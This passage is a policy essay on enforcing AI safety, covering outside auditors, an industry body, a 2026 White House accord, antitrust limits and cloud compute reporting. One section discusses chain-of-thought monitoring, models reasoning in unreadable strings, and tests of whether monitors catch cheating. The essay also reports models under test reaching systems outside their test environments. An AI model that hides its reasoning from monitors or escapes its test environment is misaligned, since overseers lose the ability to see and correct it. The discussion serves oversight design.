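### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, ordered factories that could cause heavy pollution to have an outside auditor, who would visit three times a year to measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. There were safeguards on paper. For example, an auditor could lose its licence for filing false reports and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

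In practice an auditor got more work by being lenient. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They chose about half of the factories at random and changed four things:

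1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for proper measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter only 35,000.

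The researchers also had engineers recheck some of the factories that stayed in the old system. At those factories, 29% of audit readings falsely put the factory within the legal limit. The auditors reported only 7% of factories above the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found 59% above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

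The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

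Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used its powers. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

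The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Random assignment alone might not have been enough, because a factory could still have bribed an auditor whom nobody rechecked. Over a longer period, the engineers who rechecked the audits might start taking bribes too. In each group, around 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year, even though they could be closed for it.

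According to 3ie (2019), industry representatives had fought the audit system by seeking several extensions and asking the court to reconsider the judgment that created it. The regulator still adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. J-PAL does not say whether pollution fell as a result. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the trial's benefits at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300.

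This result counts against a strong reading of Khan's claim that enforcement from above works only where peers already do most of the enforcing. More than 40% of readings were over the limit and no rival or neighbour took part in the trial, yet changing how the authorities organised the audits still reduced pollution. However, most factories that were slightly over the limit stayed slightly over. Enforcement from above seems able to restrain the worst violators without much help from peers, if the regulator gets honest information and is willing to use it.

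Pollution is easier to audit than AI safety, since two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. Two auditors with the same access to an AI model could both run the developer's tests and still disagree about whether the results show that the model is dangerous.

### A checklist

Anyone judging an enforcement arrangement can ask five questions about it. The table gives the answers for the four cases.

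| Question | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care before 2005 | FINRA | Gujarat audits in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one member's accident hurt the others? | Yes, through regulation and shared insurance | Yes, through reputation | Usually not much | No |
| Must every company take part? | In effect, to get insurance | No | Yes, by law | Yes, but many filed no audit |
| Can someone shut a violator out? | The NRC can close the plant | The association could expel it, but it could carry on making chemicals | Yes, from the whole business | The regulator can close the factory |
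| Is the inspector's pay independent of the company inspected? | Mostly, since the members share the cost | No, companies assessed themselves | Mostly, since the fees are compulsory | Yes, a central fund pays |
| Is the state ready to step in? | Yes | Not to enforce the codes | Yes, though it missed Madoff | Yes, against the worst polluters |

Answering yes to the first question means less when the members share only a reputation, as the chemical companies did, because publicity may then cost them less than safety.

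Expulsion is a strong threat only when membership is compulsory. A chemical company that left Responsible Care lost little more than the right to advertise its membership, so the association had little to threaten it with. A brokerage that FINRA expels, by contrast, has to stop trading. An AI safety body whose members could leave and keep releasing models would have as little power over them as the chemical association had over its members.

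In Gujarat's old system, an inspector who failed a company lost a customer. Paying inspectors from a central fund removes that threat, and so does sharing the cost among all member companies, but sharing doesn't help if the members as a group want lenient inspectors.

Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions an arrangement can do without. But Responsible Care's members would all have suffered from another Bhopal, and the program, which met almost none of the other conditions, did not reduce their pollution. In the Gujarat trial, pollution fell even though the factories had no stake in each other's behaviour. Some AI developers point out that an accident at one company would hurt them all. That is a reason to set up a safety body, but they would still have to give it the power to stop a member's release, or let a regulator do so.

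## Setting up an industry body and outside audits for AI developers

AI developers already have an industry body, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. No company would pay a fine for leaving the body or failing to hire an auditor.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum is a non-profit that identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps governments and others share information. According to its *Membership* page, a company applying to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute. Thomas wrote in April 2026 that every major frontier developer except xAI was a member.

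The member companies run the Frontier Model Forum themselves. The board listed in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) has six people, one from each member company, and four of them work in policy or external affairs. The Forum's working groups cover biological risks, cyberattacks, the security of models and companies' written safety policies. It has also supported research grants, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

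The sharing agreement serves the members' own interests, because a developer that learns how attackers got past a rival's safeguards can fix its own before they try the same method on it. The Forum has no comparable arrangement for dealing with a member that releases a model too early. None of these activities involves inspecting members, and a company that left could keep selling its models, as xAI has done without being a member.

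### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, under which each company should have four layers of control:

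1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

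Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive their customers.

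Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord does not specify what a model must pass before release. The internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with lax controls that worked as designed would pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

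The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

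Because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply, it could show draft standards to several firms and pick one that likes them. If the auditor helps write the standards instead, it will later be judging its own work.

The Forum and the accord also have different members. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing power to several developers, belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord. NVIDIA and xAI signed the accord but are not on the Forum's list.

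### Keeping AI reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs that the model is planning something harmful. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged developers to keep this kind of monitoring possible. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), recommends that developers measure how well a reader can spot misbehaviour from the reasoning, publish the scores and use them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. The researchers could not commit their employers to these steps.

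A real commitment to keep models' reasoning readable would be hard for peers to enforce. A model might work faster if it reasoned in strings of numbers that no person can read. A developer that allowed this would gain on the others, and its customers might not notice. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning makes a model harder to copy through distillation, but it also stops customers from checking whether the reasoning is still readable.

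An outside auditor with access to a model's full reasoning could check whether it reveals cheating by setting up tests in which the model is likely to cheat and counting how often someone reading the reasoning catches it. That makes readable reasoning a good early subject for the accord's auditors, who otherwise have few agreed tests to apply.

### Three proposals for something stronger

Thomas wants Congress to turn the Forum into a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) like FINRA. Every developer above a certain size, measured by computing power, revenue or research spending, would have to join. The Forum would write and enforce the rules, and its members' fees would fund it. A new federal agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body.

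*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market in regulation instead. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails. Hadfield and Clark hope that regulators competing for clients will invent better and cheaper methods than a government agency would.

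The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies approved by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers do by misusing their models. Thomas explains that if one member's safety lapse led the government to withdraw its approval of a body, every member would lose this protection. A California bill, SB 813, also offers liability benefits to developers that pass an outside check.

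### Voluntary or compulsory?

A voluntary arrangement can start quickly. The companies signed the accord on the day they met Trump, while Duball describes Congress as deadlocked and Trump as opposed to federal legislation. Companies can also drop a voluntary rule that turns out badly more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

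The developer most tempted to skip a test is also the one most likely to stay out of a voluntary industry body. A compulsory rule removes much of the disadvantage of being careful, because every rival has to meet the same requirement.

Ball's legal protection would attract some developers that an appeal to conscience would not, but it limits how strict the rules can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protection is worth $200 million a year to a developer. The developer will follow rules that cost it $50 million. But if the certifying body orders a delay that would cost $500 million, the developer is better off giving up its certificate and releasing the model. The protection may also be worth least for the worst accidents. Thomas observes that developers already discount their liability for a catastrophe because they could not pay the damages anyway.

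A compulsory body needs a definition of who must join. A threshold based only on computing power will go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it, so Thomas has good reason to include revenue and research spending as well. None of his measures alone would bring in a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download.

### Who writes the rules?

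Developers are the first to learn how their models fail, and they know the most about it. Thomas would have them send research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules. Minor rule changes, such as updating a test, would take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them afterwards. Larger changes would need public comment and the agency's approval within months. A legislature could not update the rules that quickly to keep up with the technology.

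In 2026, company leaders proposed sharing some oversight with the G7 governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises the governments to accept, provided that they and civil society groups help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. Outside participation matters most at the start, when the drafters decide which dangers to test for.

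Small developers can lose out even when the government helps set the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026 and kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers. Competitors that haven't seen the rules can't comply with them or complain when another company breaks them.

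The drafters also have to choose between rules about process and rules about outcomes. A process rule might require a developer to test every model for 30 days. An auditor can easily confirm this, but a developer could comply by running useless tests. An outcome rule might forbid releasing a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, which requires someone to measure whether a model can do that. Thomas objects that in a regulatory market the government would have to duplicate the private regulators' work, running its own tests to check their results. He prefers process rules because they are easier to verify.

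Rules that are easy to verify can still fail to improve outcomes. Outside auditors certified the chemical companies' procedures, with no discernible effect on their emissions. One of Thomas's examples avoids this problem by combining the two kinds of rule. A model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must go through further tests, and poor results on those can block its release.

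### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the text doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle a conflict of interest. Her company sells such audits, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business, but she is right about the omission. A developer could ask its auditor a few easy questions and publish the favourable answers, which customers might mistake for a verdict on the whole system.

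A licence that the government can withdraw gives auditors a reason to be honest, but the reason is weak when an auditor has few clients. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who pay equal fees, and one of them wants a lenient report. An honest report costs the auditor that client. A lenient report costs it the licence, and therefore all *n* clients, if the government finds out. Honesty pays when

(chance that the government finds out) × *n* > 1

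For an auditor with 20 clients, honesty is more profitable if the chance of being caught cheating is above 5%. With two clients the chance has to be above 50%, and with one client honesty is never more profitable. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor might well depend on one or two of them. A regulatory market for frontier AI would therefore need the government to recheck much of the auditors' work, whereas occasional checks might be enough in an industry with thousands of companies.

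The Gujarat trial suggests a simpler remedy, paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them to companies. The Forum could collect the money from its members, but an agency should assign the auditors if the members would all prefer lenient ones.

Developers have some good reasons to want to choose their auditors. Few people are competent to do this work, and an auditor who handles a model's weights must be able to protect them from theft. An agency could address both concerns by keeping a list of qualified, secure firms and assigning them at random. A developer could reject a firm for a stated reason, such as a contract with a competitor. A second firm could repeat a sample of the tests.

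### What may auditors see and publish?

An auditor with the least access can only question the finished model, as a customer would. An auditor with more access can also examine the model's weights and unedited reasoning, read internal documents and interview staff. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that questioning the model alone misses too much. A model may fail only on prompts that nobody thought to try, and an auditor who sees how the developer trained and tested it has a better idea of where to look for failures.

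Giving more outsiders access increases the risk that someone will leak the model's weights or a trade secret. Auditors can do most of their work on the developer's computers, which lowers this risk but lets the developer see what they are looking for.

Auditors face a similar tension over what to publish. Customers need to know who did the audit, what it covered and what it left out. They don't need a description of how the model helped with a pathogen, which would be useful to a thief. Developers will also show auditors less if they expect what they show to be made public.

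The supervisor could receive the full report. Other members could see how each company compares, as the chief executives of American nuclear companies do. The public could get a short version that gives the scope, the main findings and whether the developer released the model despite an objection. The auditor should write the short version, because a developer would be tempted to quote only the good parts.

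### Penalties and supervision

If a developer releases a model in breach of the rules, Thomas would allow fines, a temporary suspension of the model and, in extreme cases, a ban on the developer operating at all. If the Forum failed to act, the supervising agency could itself go to court to suspend the model.

Suspension is easier to impose before a release than after it. Once thousands of businesses have built a model into their products, they will lobby against a suspension, and a model that anyone can download can't be recalled. The industry body therefore needs the power to withhold approval before release. The argument for milder penalties is that members talk more freely to inspectors who can't shut them down. That approach seems to have worked for nuclear power, but there the regulator could shut plants down.

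The industry body also needs a supervisor. The closest thing to one now is the accord's task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A group so close to the president can get a chief executive's attention quickly. But it depends on an administration that also wants American AI to grow fast, and the accord gives it no power to impose penalties.

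Thomas prefers a new agency, with some of the expertise now at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. That centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A new agency would face the same political pressure unless the law that created it protected its staff and budget.

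The table compares the accord with the three proposals.

| | White House accord | Thomas's supervised SRO | Regulatory markets | Ball's certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, above a certain size | Yes | No, but those that do get legal protection |
| Who writes the detailed rules? | Each company, with joint meetings on standards | The industry body, subject to a federal agency | Private regulators, to meet the government's goals | Private bodies that the government approves |
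| Who checks compliance? | An auditor the company hires | The industry body or outside auditors | The private regulator the developer chooses | The certifying body |
| What is the heaviest penalty? | None | A ban on operating | No approval, so no release | Loss of legal protection |

Thomas thinks the other proposals come to resemble an SRO once someone fills in the details. He is partly right, but they keep competition between rule-makers, which an SRO gives up. That competition could produce better tests, but it could also let developers choose the most lenient rule-maker, as Gujarat's factories did with auditors.

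Ball's shared penalty is meant to prevent this. If ten developers belong to one body and the protection is worth $200 million a year to each, a lapse by one puts $1.8 billion of the others' money at risk, so they have good reason to inspect it. In a body with two members, a lapse puts only $200 million of the other member's money at risk, which is why Thomas would require a minimum number of members. But a government may not dare to withdraw approval from a body that includes every leading developer.

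### Capture by a dozen members

Economists say that an industry has *captured* its regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. An AI industry body might have a dozen members, each rich and politically influential, so it looks easy for them to capture.

A 1980 vote shows how commercial interests can capture a safety body. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. When a manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic tubing for electrical wiring, steel interests recruited 230 people to join, attend the annual meeting and vote against the proposal. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

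Thomas accepts that capture is a real danger but replies that every form of regulation faces it, including the present one. Technology companies already shape AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see, and an SRO would replace this with a formal process that includes outsiders. He responds to the worry that large companies will write rules to keep out small ones by pointing out that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so compliance costs add little to the barrier.

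His reply about small companies holds only if the threshold for joining stays high. The developers who objected to the secret framework in August evidently thought that rules for the leaders would affect them too. Companies could also keep lobbying Congress and the supervising agency after an SRO was set up.

Thomas would give every member company a seat on the board and add independent directors, whom the agency would have to approve, but he doesn't say how many. With 12 members, the independents would need at least 13 seats to outvote the companies, for a total of 25. A smaller board on which the companies elect a few representatives would be easier to run. The agency should also be able to impose a rule that the board refuses to write, because a veto over bad rules doesn't help when the members leave out a necessary one.

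### When competitors may not act together

The manufacturer of plastic tubing sued under antitrust law, and in 1988 the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict in its favour. Antitrust law protected the manufacturer from a captured safety body, but it also limits what AI developers may do to each other for the sake of safety.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may delay its own model, and a cloud provider may normally turn away a customer, as long as each decides alone. But rival developers who agree to hold back their models are limiting what they sell, and cloud providers who agree to cut off a developer are organising a boycott. Courts condemn some such agreements without hearing any justification. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

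Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their refusal was the kind of horizontal check that Khan and Roy describe. In 1978 the Court ruled against an engineers' society that banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to do dangerous work, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the problem. AI developers who want to slow down together because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

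In *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe considers how the AI industry might regulate itself without violating antitrust law. Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason, a more lenient test, to the ethical standards of professions such as medicine and law. O'Keefe suggests that a professional body for AI engineers might forbid its members to build unsafe systems, provided that the standard did not directly set prices or output and that it corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge safety for themselves. He claims only that there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, and doesn't predict that the standard would pass. It would be particularly hard for a ban on releasing models to meet the condition about output.

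*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the others also pause related work until they have adequate safeguards. In one version, the developers agree on this among themselves. In another, each signs a contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if a model from any of the auditor's clients fails. The law could also require the pause. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as a problem to solve. A common auditor may look less like a pact between rivals, but a court could still find that there was a pact if every developer signed up knowing that the others had too.

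Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves developers more room to cooperate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Ordinary safety work, such as sharing reports of attacks or developing a common test, carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing when to release a model, because each company remains free to decide what to do with the information.

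AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the accord's task force, so the companies can hardly assume that the task force's support for joint standards extends to a joint delay.

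On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Similar statements do not prove an agreement by themselves, but even a weak case can make a company's lawyers nervous about further safety meetings. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

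Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to issue and harder to abuse, and it would probably be enough for shared tests and a common auditor. It would not have stopped the subscribers from suing, because a letter from the Justice Department describes only what the department intends to do, and private customers can still sue. Developers that want to jointly refuse to release a model would need a law that allows it, and Congress could require an agency to approve each refusal.

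## Cloud providers, customers and insurers as enforcers

Antitrust law is less of an obstacle for a cloud provider, customer or insurer that acts alone, and each of them has something a developer needs. It is unclear whether any of them would withhold it because the developer had skipped a safety test.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate how large the customer's training run could be. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the customer keeps it busy 40% of the time. With 100,000 such chips, the customer performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

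A cloud provider can't easily tell what a customer is training, or whether anyone has tested the result. To find out, it would have to look through the customer's data and code, and customers expect it not to, especially if it sells a competing model.

In 2023 Egan and Heim argued that the US government should require computing providers to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check their customers to catch money launderers. Heim and colleagues broadened the idea in 2024. According to *Beyond Training*, they proposed that providers could secure computing power, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules.

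A system built on this idea might work as follows:

1. A customer that wants more than a set amount of computing proves who it is and who owns it.
2. The provider keeps a running total of the computing the customer uses.
3. When the total passes a threshold, the provider reports the training run to a government agency.
4. The agency looks for the developer's own report on the same model, including its safety tests.
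5. If it finds none, it asks the developer why, and it can order the provider to suspend service.

Step 4 works even though the provider doesn't know about the tests. The provider only has to show that somebody has probably trained a large model, and the agency can then ask to see the tests.

Existing laws put the duty to report on the developer instead. A US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, which is in force, imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ operations.

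A developer can stay under such a threshold by building on an existing model, or by training a smaller model and giving it more computing power when it answers questions. It could also split its work between providers so that no provider sees all of it. *Beyond Training* points out that identity checks suit a few large customers with long training runs better than the huge number of small, automated requests that come once a model is in use. Google trains its models on its own computers, so no outside provider could report it or cut it off.

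### The November 2026 chip rule

The US government has given data centres a strong reason to check their customers, though its aim is to restrict China, not to make AI safer. American export rules already limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in another country. In November, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to prevent this (BIS, 2026).

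The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main details:

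- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. NVIDIA's H100 chip scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach it.
- Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer across several linked sites.
- The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold after the chips arrive, even if whoever holds the chips took no part in the original sale.
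- Data centres that already served these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

This can work without BIS inspecting every data centre in the world, because a data centre needs more chips every year or two to stay competitive, and a seller that wants to stay within the law will ask who its customers are. But a seller might prefer not to ask, because the rule depends on what it knows. US export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, although this is harder to prove than actual knowledge.

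The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it covers a Chinese developer but not an American one, regardless of how thoroughly each tests its models. But a safety rule could use the same system. Data centres would already be identifying their large customers and adding up how much each one uses, and the government could make permission depend on a test report. It is too early to tell how well the system works. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

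### When would a provider cut a customer off?

Suppose a cloud provider makes $400 million from a developer that is breaking a safety rule. If an agency discovers that the provider knew and did nothing, the penalty is $2 billion. The provider will cut the developer off only if

(chance that the agency finds out) × $2 billion > $400 million

which requires a chance above 20%. The answer changes a lot with the provider's circumstances, as these invented cases show.

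| Situation | Cost to the provider of acting | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is sure of the violation | $400 million | 20% |
| It is only half sure | $400 million | 40% |
| It also owns shares in the developer that would lose $1 billion | $1.4 billion | 70% |
| It only has to report the developer, which costs it $20 million in goodwill | $20 million | 1% |

The last row suggests requiring less of cloud providers. A law that made them report suspicious customers, and let an agency decide whether to suspend service, would need far less detection to work. Providers would also not have to judge whether a model is dangerous, or pay damages if they cut off an innocent customer.

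A provider that acts alone may also achieve little. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if one of them refused service over a safety rule, the others could take over some of the work. The provider that refused would lose just as much money whether or not the others did. This is another reason to put the same legal duty on all of them.

### What customers can put in a contract

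Deployers see how a model behaves in their own work, and they can withhold payment and future orders. A large deployer can ask for much more information before it signs, when the developer still wants the sale. A hospital group, for example, could ask for a contract in which

- the developer states which safety tests it ran and hands over the auditor's report;
- the developer reports serious incidents within a fixed number of days;
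- the hospitals can leave without penalty if any of these statements is false;
- the developer pays for harm from faults it knew about.

Under terms like these, a company that skips a test breaks a promise to its customers. Even if the skipped test harmed no customer, a false statement about it would give every customer with such a contract grounds to leave, and perhaps to sue.

Most deployers have little reason to bargain for contract terms that help prevent catastrophes. A hospital cares whether the model gets drug doses right, but it gains almost nothing by learning whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and it may have to pay more or give up another term to find out. Smaller deployers usually take the developer's standard contract or go without. So contract terms will probably do more for accuracy and privacy than for preventing catastrophes, unless a government or an insurer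 insists on stronger safety terms.

Governments are the obvious exception, because they buy on behalf of the public and can put the same clause in every contract they sign. A government could refuse to buy any model that hasn't had an independent safety audit, and it wouldn't need a new industry-wide law to do so.

### Why weak rules on deployers can backfire

Safety rules that cover only deployers may make AI products less safe, though legislators may prefer them because deployers' products are in public use. In a game-theoretic model of the supply chain, a developer first chooses how safe and how capable to make a general-purpose AI system. A deployer then adapts the system to a particular use, can improve it further, and shares the revenue with the developer. A low safety minimum for the deployer alone can make the finished product less safe than having no rule. Suitable minimums for both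 companies can make the product safer and leave both better off.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose customers pay another $30 million for each unit of safety, up to six, and the developer and the deployer split that money equally. The developer's first four units cost it $10 million each, and any more cost $20 million each. The deployer, which has to work with a system it didn't build, pays $20 million for every unit.

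| Rule | Units from developer | Units from deployer | Total safety | Developer's gain | Deployer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | $20 million | $60 million |
| The deployer's product must reach 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | $45 million | −$15 million |
| The developer must supply 5 and the deployer 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | $30 million | $70 million |

With no rule, the developer supplies four units of safety because each costs $10 million and earns it $15 million. Under the weak rule, which requires three units, the developer can supply none because the law will force the deployer to supply them. The deployer loses money on safety but stays in the market if it earns enough from the rest of the product. The weak rule can therefore result in less safety than the developer would have supplied voluntarily.

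The rule in the third row solves a different problem. Without it, neither company will pay $20 million for an extra unit that earns it only $15 million. If each must add one, each pays $20 million and earns $30 million from the two units. Both companies might support this rule once they saw the figures, though each would rather the other paid for both units.

Everyone gains in this example because customers pay for safety. They will pay for fewer wrong answers, but nobody pays a developer extra to protect strangers, so a rule against catastrophic risks may need to impose a loss on somebody.

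### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A customer can also use its buying power against a safety rule. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude or technically block a forbidden use. The Pentagon had worked under these terms without complaint, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

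That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a "supply chain risk" on March 3.

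More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. Customers can deter a violation only if many of them leave a developer at about the same time, which is hard for them to arrange. The government set off something similar within days by publicly naming Anthropic and threatening the contractors that stayed, but it did so because Anthropic had kept a restriction.

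The government argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that keeps a say in lawful operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a Pentagon memorandum that cites Anthropic's ability to change its models and an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. The memorandum's author, Emil Michael, feared that Anthropic might disable its software. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology reserving control over lawful military uses.

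Anthropic replied that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The California court found no evidence to the contrary. The court also noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about the contract to say "I think we are very close here".

The two sides have each won in a different court, under different laws:

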